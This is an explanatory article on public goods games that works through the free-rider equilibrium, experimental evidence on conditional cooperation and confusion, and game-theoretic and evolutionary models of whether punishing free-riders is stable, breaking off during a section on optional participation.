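# Punishment, reward and reputation in public goods games, and whether punishing free-riders is a stable solution

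## The public goods game and why contributing nothing is the equilibrium

A public goods game is a model from game theory, and a standard experiment in economics, for situations in which a group does best if all its members help pay for something, but each member does best by letting the others pay. Street lighting is the usual example, since it serves people whether or not they paid for it. In the laboratory, the good is money. Each player receives some tokens and privately decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among the players, whatever each put in. A player who puts in little or nothing and still collects a share is a free-rider.

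Economists, biologists and psychologists use the game to study how groups limit free-riding. They let players pay to fine or reward one another, make reputations public, or give an authority the power to enforce contributions. Fines raise contributions in many experiments, but they are puzzling because they cost the punisher money. Researchers ask whether people really pay to punish free-riders, whether punishment lasts, and whether it leaves the group better off. The baseline for answering these questions is what happens in the game when nobody can enforce anything.

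### Four players with 20 tokens each

The economists Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, write the earnings of player i in one round as

πᵢ = y − gᵢ + a(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

Here y is the endowment, gᵢ is player i's contribution (from 0 to y), and n is the group size. The marginal per capita return (MPCR), a, is what each player gets back from one token put into the fund. The dilemma exists when a is below 1 and a times n is above 1. If a were above 1, each player would gain by contributing. If a times n were below 1, contributions would reduce the group's total earnings.

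Fehr and Gächter used groups of four, an endowment of 20 tokens and a = 0.4, and several later experimenters kept those numbers. If all four players give everything, each gets back 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. If one player gives nothing and the other three give everything, the free-rider ends up with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 tokens and the others with 24 each.

| Players who give all 20 tokens | Each giver earns | Each free-rider earns | Group total |
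| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

Any giver in the table who kept everything instead would earn 12 more, going from 32 to 44, 24 to 36, 16 to 28 or 8 to 20. The gain is always the same because a player loses 1 and gets back a for each token put in the fund, a net change of −1 + a = −0.6, whatever the other players contribute. Contributing zero is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best whatever the others do. It follows that zero from everybody is the only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. In every other outcome, somebody is giving something and would earn more by giving less.

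The group, however, gains 0.6 from the same token, because it pays 0.4 to each of four players, or 1.6 altogether. A player who switches to free-riding gains 12 and reduces the earnings of each of the other three by 8, so the group loses 12. Efficiency, the group's earnings after all fees and fines as a share of what full contribution would yield, is 80/128 in equilibrium, or 62.5 percent. A remedy has to beat that figure, because if fees and fines push the group's earnings below 80 tokens, its members would have done better with no cooperation at all.

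### Why repetition does not help, in theory

Most experiments run for several rounds, and the experimenter usually announces how many. If all players are rational, care only about maximising their own money, and know this about each other, they won't contribute even in early rounds to keep the others giving. In a ten-round game, everyone gives zero in round ten because there are no later rounds to influence. Players can work this out in round nine and see that nothing they do can change round ten, so they give zero then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

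This argument depends heavily on the assumption that everyone reasons this way and knows that the others do. Suppose three of the four players give whatever their groupmates gave on average in the previous round. An extra token from the fourth player costs that player 0.6 now. In the next round, each of the other three gives an extra third of a token, which returns 0.4 to the fourth player. Their matching in the round after that returns about 0.27 more, so the token pays for itself if at least two rounds remain. A purely selfish player who thinks the others may be matching therefore has a reason to give until near the end. To find out how much players give for this reason, experimenters compare partner matching, where groups stay together across rounds, with stranger matching, where the experimenter reshuffles them every round.

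### What people do without enforcement

Real players contribute at first, but their contributions fall as the game is repeated. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt of 12 experiments in which contributing nothing was the dominant strategy and nobody could punish. Average contributions in the first rounds were between 40 and 60 percent of the endowment. In the final round, 73 percent of the 1,042 players gave nothing, and many of the rest gave very little. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) later pooled 237 games from 129 studies, with 17,940 participants. Average contributions started at 49 percent and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round.

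Fehr and Gächter's own groups played ten rounds without punishment. Strangers gave an average of 3.7 of their 20 tokens per round, and partners gave 7.5. By the last round the averages had fallen to 1.9 and 3.2, and 75 percent of the strangers and 53 percent of the partners gave nothing. The partners' higher contributions fit the strategic motive just described. But strangers also gave, even though they had less than a 0.05 percent chance of meeting the same three people in the next round and would not have recognised them.

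So a good explanation has to cover both the giving and its decay. The two main candidates differ on whether players understand the game when they start.

### Conditional cooperation

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked 44 Zurich students to fill in a table for the same four-player game. For each average amount the other three might give, from 0 to 20 tokens, the students wrote down what they would give. A die roll then picked one member of each group whose table counted for real money, and the average of the other three members' ordinary contributions decided which row applied. The students played only once, so they could not have been giving to build a reputation or to get the others to give more later.

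Half of them, 22 students, gave more when the others gave more. Economists call such players conditional cooperators. Thirteen wrote zero in all 21 rows. Six had hump-shaped tables, in which their contributions rose until the others gave about 10 tokens and then fell. The remaining three fitted none of these types. Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most tended to give less than the others, and only 11.9 percent of the entries in conditional cooperators' tables were higher than the average contribution they were responding to.

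This shading is enough to unravel cooperation, because people who give a little less than they expect from others will see lower contributions, expect less and give less again. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) tested this with 140 students in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*. Each student filled in the table and also played ten rounds among strangers, guessing each time what the others would give. This time 55 percent were conditional cooperators and 23 percent were free-riders. The students' guesses moved roughly 40 percent of the way towards the contributions they had just seen.

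Fischbacher and Gächter then simulated the ten rounds under different assumptions. When players gave exactly what they expected others to give, contributions stayed at the opening level of 8 tokens. With four copies of the average player, who gives 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 times what the others are expected to give, contributions fell much as the real ones had, except that they levelled off towards the end. If these four players expect each round to repeat the last, their average contribution drops from 8 tokens to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1, which is about a tenth of the endowment by the fourth round. Real players revise their expectations more slowly, so their contributions decline more gently. Free-riders speed up the decline, but it happens even in a group without any.

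### The rival account: players are learning the game

Perhaps, though, many players contribute at first because they misunderstand the rules, and stop once they learn what earns them more. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and the biologist Stuart West revived this old idea in 2013 with a control treatment, which *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2022) describes in detail. Participants put virtual coins into a "black box" that paid uncertain returns. They were actually playing a public goods game with one another, but they didn't know about their groupmates or the payoff formula, so neither kindness nor resentment could influence their choices. Contributions started at 40 to 50 percent and fell to about 15 percent by round 16, following nearly the same curve as in the ordinary game.

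Two similar curves can have different causes. People who have no idea what a box does may well start somewhere in the middle and drift towards whatever earns more, while people who know the rules give and stop giving for other reasons. Burton-Chellew and West accept that the resemblance does not confirm learning, but argue that one cannot rule out self-interest without assuming that players understood the game perfectly.

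Trial and error works only if players can see how their own contributions affect their earnings, which is harder in a large group or with a high a because more of their earnings come from the others' contributions. Burton-Chellew and West measure the share of the possible range of earnings that a player controls as (1 − a) / ((1 − a) + a(n − 1)), which is one third in the four-player example. Across the pooled 237 games, contributions fell faster where this share was larger. In their own black box experiments, contributions fell from 46 to 15 percent over 16 rounds in groups of three with a = 0.4, but were still about half at the end in groups of twelve or with a raised to 0.8. Players in these harder versions were probably learning slowly rather than not at all, because when Burton-Chellew and West ran them for 40 rounds, final contributions came down to 6.2 tokens out of 20 with a = 0.8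 and to 5.4 in groups of twelve.

Games with *a* above 1 support the same conclusion. In these games, giving everything is best for both the giver and everyone else, so selfish and kind players should both give 100 percent. In ten such games, the average opening contribution was 66 percent.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation...*, returned to the ordinary game with four players, 20 tokens and a = 0.4. Their 616 participants in Lausanne played nine rounds, and only the feedback varied. When players saw only their own earnings, contributions fell from 49 to 18 percent. When they saw only what their groupmates gave, contributions fell from 47 to 29 percent, which was not significantly faster than the decline with no feedback. Contributions fell faster when players saw their earnings as well as what their groupmates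 gave, although anyone who understood the rules could already have calculated those earnings.

They also measured confusion. Before the main game, each participant played one round with three computers that chose at random, and 82 percent contributed something, even though this helped nobody. When asked afterwards whether a player trying to maximise earnings should consider the others' contributions, only 25 percent correctly answered no. Of those asked about their motives, 54 percent chose making as much money as possible for themselves and 28 percent chose avoiding unequal outcomes.

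These results are hard to reconcile with the view that everyone understands the game and that contributions decline only because players are disappointed. But Camerer (2013), in *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality*, answered the 2013 paper with evidence from other treatments, other cultures and brain studies that people give on purpose. Fischbacher and Gächter point to a 1988 experiment by James Andreoni in which cooperation resumed after a restart. Players who had simply learned that contributing nothing pays best would have had no reason to start giving again.

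The most direct way to test whether players give out of confusion is to tell them the selfish answer and see whether they still give. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, ran this test with 93 students in Munich, in groups of three with a = 0.5. About half of the students read an extra paragraph explaining that giving zero maximises a player's own income whatever the others do. Those students gave 7.5 tokens on average over ten rounds, against 9.1 for the rest, and two thirds of them were conditional cooperators. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few groups the experiment could reliably have detected only a gap of about 3.4 tokens or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of confusion. It is more telling that students who had read the explanation still gave over a third of their endowment.

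In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained participants more thoroughly than usual and found that they gave significantly more to humans than to computers. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that, despite the training, 74 percent of participants in one of the two experiments failed the comprehension question from Burton-Chellew's earlier work. They also noted that about 40 percent of another team's sample of 2,042 people misunderstood the game. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) added in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that the design had no comparison group with ordinary training, and that participants also gave substantial amounts to the computers.

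On this evidence both accounts are partly right. Some of the giving in the first round is error, probably a good deal of it, given how many people gave money to computers. Some of it persists after instruction and depends on whether other people benefit. The mix matters for punishment because conditional cooperators who resent free-riders have a motive to pay to fine them, while confused money-maximisers do not. The money-maximisers will still respond to fines, because fines change which contribution earns the most.

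### Four meanings of "stable"

Researchers use "stable" in at least four senses when they ask whether punishment is a stable solution, and a claim that is true in one sense can be false in another.

- An equilibrium among rational players: no player gains by changing only their own choice. Zero contributions are stable in this sense. Full contribution is not, since any player can move from 32 tokens to 44.
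- A strategy that survives evolutionary competition. Nobody needs to reason here; strategies that earn more spread through imitation or inheritance. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, a rare alternative cannot displace it. For punishers the dangerous alternative is the second-order free-rider, who contributes but leaves the cost of punishing to others.
- Behaviour that persists over rounds, which is a matter of observation. The exact matchers in Fischbacher and Gächter's simulation hold their 8 tokens round after round, even though each of them could earn more in the last round by keeping everything.
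- An institution that people choose and keep. Some experimenters let players vote on a system of fines, or move between a group that has one and a group that does not. A system that keeps contributions high still fails this test if its members vote it out or leave.

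## Game theory: when a rational player would punish

Any player in the four-player example gains 12 tokens by keeping everything, so a fine of at least 12 tokens would remove the reason to free-ride. Economists model such fines as peer punishment, which adds a second stage to the round. Players contribute as before, see what each of the others gave, and can then pay to reduce another player's earnings. The punishment ratio is the number of tokens the punished player loses for each token the punisher spends. At a ratio of 3 to 1, a 12-token fine costs the punisher 4 tokens.

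### Why a selfish player's threat is empty

Backward induction starts with the punishment stage. If one player has kept everything and the other three have given everything, a contributor who punishes the free-rider loses tokens and can't change what anyone gave. A player who cares only about money and will never meet these people again therefore spends nothing on punishment. Everyone can foresee this at the first stage, so they all give zero, just as they would without the punishment stage. Fehr and Gächter point out that backward induction extends this result to every round of a ten-round game with a known end.

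Full contribution backed by threats of punishment is a Nash equilibrium of the two-stage game. Suppose each of the four players plans to give 20 tokens and to spend 4 tokens fining anyone who gives less. A lone free-rider would gain 12 tokens and lose 36, so nobody does better by changing only their own plan. Nobody has to pay for a fine, because everyone contributes. But a selfish player would refuse to pay for the fine if someone did free-ride. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such plans because it requires each player's plan to be the best choice at every point the game could reach, including points nobody expects to reach. In the one-shot game with selfish players, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is zero contributions and zero punishment.

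### Who pays the 4 tokens?

Even if the players would all like to see the free-rider fined, each would prefer someone else to pay.

| After one player free-rides | Free-rider | Contributor who pays | Each other contributor | Group total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody pays for a fine | 44 | – | 24 | 116 |
| One contributor spends 4 tokens | 32 | 20 | 24 | 100 |

The contributor who pays to punish ends with 20 tokens, no more than if nobody had cooperated. Second-order free-riders, who leave the punishing to someone else, keep 24.

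The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that rational people help a large group only if they face a separate incentive, such as a penalty for staying out. Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, pointed out that Olson had explained how an incentive affects the person who receives it, but not why anyone would make the sacrifice needed to provide it. Since everybody benefits when a free-rider starts contributing, providing the incentive is itself a public good. Price and colleagues (2002), citing the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi's 1986 work for the same point, add that the problem recurs at every higher level, because punishing people who fail to punish also requires a sacrifice.

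Each successive threat costs less to carry out. To make a selfish player contribute the 4 tokens, the others must threaten a fine of at least 4, which costs 1.33 tokens to impose. To make somebody pay that 1.33, they must threaten a fine that costs 0.44 to impose, and so on, with each cost a third of the one before. The cost never reaches zero, though, and a strictly selfish player won't give up even a hundredth of a token for nothing. The last threat is therefore not credible, and neither are the threats that depend on it. A fairly weak unselfish motive might be enough to make them credible, provided players can see who failed to punish whom.

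Oliver argued that paying for an incentive is rational when the extra contributions it brings in are worth more to the payer than it costs, which can be true even when contributing is irrational. A token put into the fund returns 0.4 to the player who gave it. But if spending 4 tokens on a fine persuades a free-rider to give 20 tokens next time, each group member, including the punisher, gets 8 tokens, or 2 for every token the punisher spent. A player could therefore sensibly free-ride while paying to stop others from doing so. Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, found that cooperation in punishing is surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in contributing, and suggested that this kind of hypocrisy may help start collective action.

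All of this depends on there being a next time.

### Repetition without a known end

Suppose the players never know which round will be the last. Each values a token in the next round at δ tokens now, where δ is between 0 and 1 and can reflect impatience or the probability that the game continues. For now, suppose there are no fines and everyone follows a rule that game theorists call grim trigger. Each player gives 20 tokens every round until someone gives less, and then gives nothing ever again.

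A player who keeps to it earns 32 tokens every round. A player who free-rides earns 44 once and 20 in every later round, gaining 12 now and losing 12 in each round after that. The later losses are worth 12(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which equals 12δ/(1 − δ). Free-riding therefore does not pay if

12 ≤ 12δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 12/24 = 0.5

The 24 is the difference between the 44 tokens a player earns by free-riding and the 20 they earn once cooperation collapses. The condition is fairly easy to meet, since a game that continues with probability one half after each round lasts only two rounds on average. The threat is also credible, because giving nothing is each player's best choice once the others have stopped giving.

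For other versions of the game, the threshold is (1 − a)/(a(n − 1)). The effect of group size depends on whether adding members reduces each member's return per token. If each token still returns 0.4 to everyone in a group of ten, the threshold falls to 0.17. If the fund still multiplies contributions by 1.6 and splits the result ten ways, the threshold rises to 0.58.

Full contribution is only one of the outcomes that patient players can sustain. According to a family of results known as the folk theorem, if players value the future enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each player more than they could secure alone, which here is 20 tokens a round. Some of these patterns are quite unfair, such as three players giving everything while the fourth never gives anything. The givers still earn 24 each. A giver who stopped would earn 36 once and 20 afterwards,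 so this arrangement holds if δ is at least 12/16, or 0.75. An arrangement with only two givers cannot last, because they would earn 16 each. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, whatever the value of δ.

Grim trigger also harms innocent players in groups of more than two. A contributor who responds to a free-rider by withdrawing 20 tokens takes 8 from the free-rider and 8 from each of the other two players. With two players, withdrawal would harm only the free-rider.

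It is also fragile. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each round that the group mistakes a given contributor for a free-rider. With four players, the chance of at least one mistake is 3.9 percent a round, so full cooperation lasts about 25 rounds on average before it collapses for good. With ten players, it lasts about 10 rounds. The errors hardly weaken the incentive to contribute, since the threshold for δ only rises from 0.5 to 0.52 in the four-player game, but they make an accidental collapse nearly certain in the long run.

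A shortfall can also be real but not the member's fault. In Wang and Zudenkova's model, members are sometimes temporarily unable to contribute, and only they know when. The others cannot tell inability from free-riding, so they have to choose between punishing blameless people and letting free-riders pretend to be unable.

More forgiving rules survive mistakes better, but they deter less. One family of them appears in *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (2019). With a zero-determinant strategy, a player adjusts their own cooperation so as to fix a linear relation between their earnings and the others' average. The generous version leaves that player earning less than the others whenever the group falls short of full cooperation. Generous strategies can form a Nash equilibrium only if

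δ ≥ (n − r)(n − 1) / ((n − 1)² + (r − 1))

where r is the factor by which the fund multiplies contributions. With n = 4 and r = 1.6 this comes to 0.75, against 0.5 for grim trigger.

### Fines in a group that lasts

A fine targets only the free-rider, and the group can keep cooperating while someone imposes it. Punishing can also be profitable. A contributor who spends 4 tokens on a 12-token fine that brings a free-rider back to giving 20 receives 8 more tokens in each later round that the effect lasts. If it lasts indefinitely, the contributor recovers the cost when 8δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, or δ ≥ 1/3. If it lasts only one round, δ must be at least 1/2.

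But the other two contributors also receive the 8 tokens without spending anything. Each of the three would like one of the others to act, so repetition makes punishment worthwhile but doesn't determine who pays for it. A group could settle this by naming an enforcer for each round and agreeing to stop all contributions if the enforcer fails to act. The enforcer then compares a cost of 4 tokens now with a loss of 12 in every later round, and pays if δ is at least 4/16, or 0.25. The fine of 12 cancels the free-rider's gain of 12. Fines thus let players cooperate at half the weight on the future that grim trigger requires. The threat of collapse still enforces the arrangement, but only a failure to punish triggers it.

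Oliver described another advantage of fines, which is that they become cheaper as cooperation spreads, while rewards become more expensive, because groups reward the members who cooperate and punish those who don't. Outweighing the 12-token temptation with rewards would take 48 tokens in every round in which all four players contribute, whereas fines that nobody triggers cost nothing. If rewards and fines cost the same per recipient, rewards are cheaper when fewer than half of the group cooperate and fines are cheaper when more than half do. This is one reason strikes, which need nearly everybody to take part, tend to rely on threats against strikebreakers, while charities, which can be funded by a few large donors, print those donors' names in the programme.

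Oliver also saw that when nearly everyone cooperates and the good does not depend on the few who don't, punishing them costs more than it returns. Enforcement then lapses, and free-riding spreads until it threatens the good and enforcement becomes worthwhile again. She saw such cycles in law enforcement and in the immunisation of schoolchildren.

The other weakness is retaliation. People who are fined often get angry, even when they accept the rule, and may punish the punisher. If the free-rider answers a 4-token punishment with one of the same size, the original punisher has lost 16 tokens. With a gain of 8 tokens a round, punishing is then worthwhile only if δ is at least two thirds, instead of one third. A selfish free-rider would retaliate only if it discouraged future fines, which it might well do.

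### Players who dislike unequal outcomes

None of these arguments applies when the group dissolves after one round, or when everyone knows which round is the last. If people still punish under those conditions, they must want something besides money. *Why social preferences matter* distinguishes retaliation in a repeated game, which is a way to earn more later, from a preference for reciprocity, which leads people to respond to hostile acts even when they have nothing to gain.

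Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, keep the assumption that players are rational and change only what some of them want. Player i's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ/(n − 1)] × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(n − 1)] × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over all the other players j. The first term, xᵢ, is the player's own money. The second is the displeasure of having less than others, with αᵢ measuring its strength, and the third is the displeasure of having more, with strength βᵢ. Dividing by n − 1 keeps these feelings from growing automatically with the size of the group. Fehr and Schmidt assume that βᵢ is no larger than αᵢ, because people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They also assume that βᵢ is at least 0 and below 1, because a player with βᵢ = 1 would throw money away just to reduce a lead. A selfish player has αᵢ = βᵢ = 0. Players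 compare only themselves with others and do not care about gaps between other people.

In the game without fines, a few selfish players are enough to end cooperation in this model. A player for whom a + βᵢ is below 1 always gives nothing, because the token's return and the relief from guilt together are worth less than the token. If the number of such players divided by n − 1 exceeds a/2, zero contributions are the only equilibrium. In the four-player example, a/2 is 0.2, and one selfish player makes the ratio one third. The three others give nothing because they dislike earning less than the free-rider.

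With fines, the same dislike of falling behind becomes useful. Take a contributor on 24 tokens facing a free-rider on 44. Spending a token on a fine narrows that gap by 2 tokens at a ratio of 3 to 1, since the free-rider loses 3 and the punisher loses 1. If the punisher minds the gap enough, this is worth a token. Fehr and Schmidt call a player an enforcer if a + βᵢ is at least 1, so that they are happy to contribute when everyone else does, and if

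c < αᵢ / [(n − 1)(1 + αᵢ) − (m − 1)(αᵢ + βᵢ)]

Here c is the cost of taking one token from another player, which is 1/3 at a ratio of 3 to 1, and m is the number of enforcers in the group. If these conditions hold for all m enforcers, there is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which everybody contributes fully, including the players who care only about money.

The formula mostly reflects which players end up with lower payoffs than others. With a = 0.4, enforcers need a β of at least 0.6. Setting β = 0.6 gives the following requirements for α.

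| Enforcers in a group of four | α needed at 5 to 1 | α needed at 3 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | above 1.5 | no value is enough |
| 2 | above 0.8 | above 2.4 |
| 3 | any allowed value | above 0.9 |

In this model, when each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the free-rider, a lone enforcer can't gain by punishing while two other contributors look on, however much the enforcer dislikes being behind. Each token spent closes the gap to the free-rider by 2 but puts the enforcer 1 token behind each onlooker, so the total gap stays the same and the enforcer is a token poorer. The onlookers are second-order free-riders, who contribute but leave the punishing to others, and the money they save makes punishing less attractive to someone who dislikes being behind.

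Two enforcers with α = 4 do succeed. In equilibrium, each spends 4 tokens to take 12 from the free-rider, who drops from 44 to 20. The enforcers also end with 20, and the fourth player, who contributed but did not punish, keeps 24. An enforcer's utility is then 20 − (4/3) × 4 = 14.7. If one enforcer saved the 4 tokens while the other still punished, the free-rider would keep 32, and the first enforcer's utility would be 24 − (4/3) × 8 − (0.6/3) × 4 = 12.5. The threat is credible because punishing gives the enforcer a higher utility than holding back. With α = 1, holding back gives the higher utility, 20.5 compared with 18.7 for punishing.

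The free-rider loses 24 tokens here, twice what deterrence requires. The enforcers keep punishing until the free-rider has no more than they do, and deterrence is a side effect.

To see how often a group would contain enough enforcers, Fehr and Schmidt took rough values of α and β from a different experiment, the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. They assigned an α of 0 to 30 percent of people, 0.5 to 30 percent, 1 to 30 percent, and 4 to 10 percent, and assumed that everyone with an α of 1 or 4 has a β of 0.6. At a ratio of 5 to 1, one player with α = 4 or two with α = 1 are enough, and 61 percent of randomly drawn groups of four would meet this condition. Fehr and Schmidt consider this roughly consistent with the high contributions that Fehr and Gächter observed when players could fine one another.

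The result is quite sensitive to the cost of punishment. At 3 to 1, a group needs two players with α = 4, or three with an α of 1 or more, and the same distribution yields such a group only about 20 percent of the time. If the model's parameters are right, one-shot cooperation should be much rarer at 3 to 1 than at 5 to 1, which can be tested. I would not put much weight on either percentage, since the distribution is coarse and, as Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge, the perfect correlation between α and β is not fully realistic.

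A deeper objection is that the players in the model react to outcomes and not to intentions. They would fine someone who got ahead by luck as readily as someone who got ahead by free-riding. Real people seem to distinguish the two. Fehr and Schmidt cite an ultimatum experiment by Sally Blount, in which people accepted lower offers from a random device than from a person. They reply that α and β can stand in for a concern with intentions as long as the unequal outcomes come from deliberate choices, as they do in the public goods game. A rival model by Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels, in which players compare themselves with the group's average, does not even explain why a contributor would fine a free-rider rather than another contributor, since either fine reduces the gap to the average equally well.

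Even where the enforcers are strong enough, full contribution is not the only equilibrium, because the proof works for any common contribution from 0 to 20 tokens. If everyone expects 5 tokens each, the enforcers will fine a player who gives 3, and nobody has a reason to give 6. Fehr and Schmidt argue that players will settle on 20 because it is the only level that is both equal for all and best for the group, which makes it an obvious choice. This is a reasonable guess about people, but it doesn't follow from the equations, and it applies only when all players benefit equally from the good. When some gain much more than others, the contributions that maximise the group's earnings no longer give everyone equal earnings, and Fehr and Schmidt predict that with enough asymmetry cooperation will fail even if players can punish.

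## Evolutionary models: whether punishers survive

Fehr and Schmidt's enforcers fine free-riders because they dislike earning less than others. The model doesn't explain where this dislike comes from, and it seems like a trait that should die out, since people who pay to fine others earn less than people who don't. Evolutionary game theory can test whether it would, using models in which each individual follows a fixed strategy and the strategies that earn more spread.

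In the standard equation, replicator dynamics, a strategy with share x of a large population changes at the rate

dx/dt = x × (the strategy's average earnings − the population's average earnings)

This equation leaves out chance, which matters in small populations. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) describes how modellers add it. Individuals usually copy someone who earns more, but they sometimes copy someone who earns less and occasionally switch to a random strategy.

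### Three strategies in one population

Take the game with four players, 20 tokens and a = 0.4, and suppose that a large population plays it in random groups. Contributors give 20 tokens and never punish. Free-riders give nothing. Punishers give 20 tokens and also pay k tokens to take f tokens from each free-rider in their group. In a group with G people who give (contributors and punishers together), D free-riders and P punishers, the earnings are

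contributor: 8G

free-rider: 20 + 8G − fP

punisher: 8G − kD

Suppose the fine f is 6 tokens and its cost k is 2, a ratio of 3 to 1. The table shows what happens to a newcomer when nearly everyone else follows one strategy.

| Nearly everyone is a | They earn | A rare contributor earns | A rare free-rider earns | A rare punisher earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Punisher | 32 | 32 | 26 | – |
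| Contributor | 32 | – | 44 | 32 |
| Free-rider | 20 | 8 | – | 2 |

Punishers resist a rare free-rider, who saves 12 tokens by not contributing but loses 6 to each of three punishers. In general, punishers resist a rare free-rider if (n − 1)f > (1 − a)y, which here means f > 4.

A rare punisher among free-riders does very badly, because giving costs 12 tokens and fining three people costs another 6. To see how common punishers must be before they can spread, let x be their share and let everyone else free-ride. Punishers earn 2 + 30x on average and free-riders earn 20 + 6x, so punishers gain ground only when x is above 0.75. The general formula for this tipping point is

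x* = [(1 − a)y + (n − 1)k] / [(n − 1)(f + k)]

Doubling both the fine and its cost lowers x* to 0.5. But as long as the fine is three times its cost, no fine can bring x* below 0.25, because the punishers' costs rise along with the fine.

In a population without free-riders, contributors and punishers both earn 32, since nobody has to pay for a fine, and their shares drift by chance. When punishers make up a share x of the population, a free-rider who appears earns 44 − 18x, which is more than 32 once punishers fall below two thirds. If one contributor turns up among 99 punishers, the chance that contributors drift past one third is about 3 percent. It is somewhat higher if stray free-riders keep appearing, because then punishers pay for fines and contributors don't. Once free-riders are common again, they take over, and punishers can't return without passing the tipping point.

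Sigmund's *Punish or perish?* describes the same two problems in words. Punishers cannot invade a population of free-riders, and contributors who don't punish can invade a population of punishers. These second-order free-riders ruin themselves by replacing the punishers, because free-riders then displace them. Each proposed solution changes an assumption in this simple model, and most deal with only one of the two problems.

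### Fining people who fail to punish

An obvious fix is to fine contributors who don't punish. In a group of one free-rider, one contributor and two punishers, the contributor saves 2 tokens by not punishing, but would lose 12 if the two punishers also fined people for failing to punish. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed punishers of this kind in 1992. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, recount that the strategy stabilised cooperation, but could stabilise any other behaviour too. If three punishers will together take 18 tokens from anyone who breaks a rule or fails to punish a rule-breaker, each member is better off following the rule, even if it requires everyone to burn 10 tokens. So the model explains why a norm lasts once it is common, but gives no reason to expect the norm to be useful.

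Drift also comes back one level up. When everyone gives and everyone punishes, a person who would never fine a bystander looks the same as a person who would. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, closed this gap with conformity. People in their model copy the successful, but they also have a slight tendency to copy the majority. If p is the share of people who follow a practice, it changes by

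p(1 − p) × [(1 − w) × (the practice's earnings advantage) + w(2p − 1)]

where w is the weight on conformity and the earnings advantage is scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The last term is positive when the practice is in the majority.

Without punishment, conformity can sustain contributions only if its strength, w, exceeds one half. Henrich and Boyd rule this out because no useful new practice could then spread. Much weaker conformity can sustain punishment. When nearly everyone means to contribute, the only offences are mistakes, so a person who never punishes saves very little. If people make mistakes 1 percent of the time and a fine costs the punisher a third of what it takes from the offender, a w of about 0.0033 is enough.

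A further stage, in which people fine those who failed to punish, lowers the required w again, because it matters only when two mistakes coincide. Each extra stage multiplies the required w by the group size times the error rate. In a group of 50 with 1 percent errors, the required w halves each time, to 0.0017 and then 0.0008. So however weak conformity is, some finite number of stages is enough for it to keep punishment stable at the last stage. Fines at that stage then make punishing worthwhile at the stage before, and so on back to contributing.

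This works only if the error rate is below one divided by the group size. With a 1 percent error rate, extra stages don't help in groups of 100 or more. Sigmund also objects that experiments had found no evidence that people punish non-punishers, and that conformity makes it harder for punishers to get started among free-riders because it favours whatever is already common. Henrich and Boyd accept that universal free-riding is also an equilibrium of their model, and they rely on competition between groups to explain why the cooperative equilibrium would spread.

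### Competition between groups

Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Richerson modeled this competition in 2003. In the model, groups sometimes come into conflict, groups with more contributors tend to win, and the winners replace the losers. Inside each group, people still copy whoever earns more.

Without punishment, free-riding usually spreads within groups faster than conflict can remove the groups it has weakened, because a free-rider earns 12 tokens more than a contributor however many of each there are. Punishers also earn less than contributors, but this gap shrinks as free-riders become rare. In the numerical example, it is 6 tokens multiplied by the share of free-riders. When 1 percent of people free-ride, punishers earn only 0.06 tokens less than contributors, one two-hundredth of the gap between contributors and free-riders. Fairly weak competition between groups can make up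 for so small a disadvantage.

The model requires groups to stay different from one another, but migration makes them more alike. Henrich and Boyd think people move between groups too much for genetic differences to last, so they argue for cultural differences instead. Cooperative groups produce more, which lets them grow faster or field larger armies. Their neighbours may also copy them because they are visibly better off, in which case no group has to die out.

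Sigmund finds it plausible that conflict between groups shaped courage and comradeship, but less plausible that it shaped the concern for fairness people show in economic games. Krasnow and colleagues note that critics have questioned both the theory of cultural group selection and the evidence for it. Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, adds that models in which punishers lose little because free-riders are rare can't explain how free-riders became rare.

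### Letting people stay out

Christoph Hauert and colleagues addressed that starting problem in 2007 by making the game optional. They added a fourth type, the loner, who takes no part and receives a fixed income. This income must be higher than what people earn when everyone free-rides (20 tokens in the example) and lower than what they earn when everyone contributes (32 tokens), so it could be 24. Only participants share the multiplied fund.

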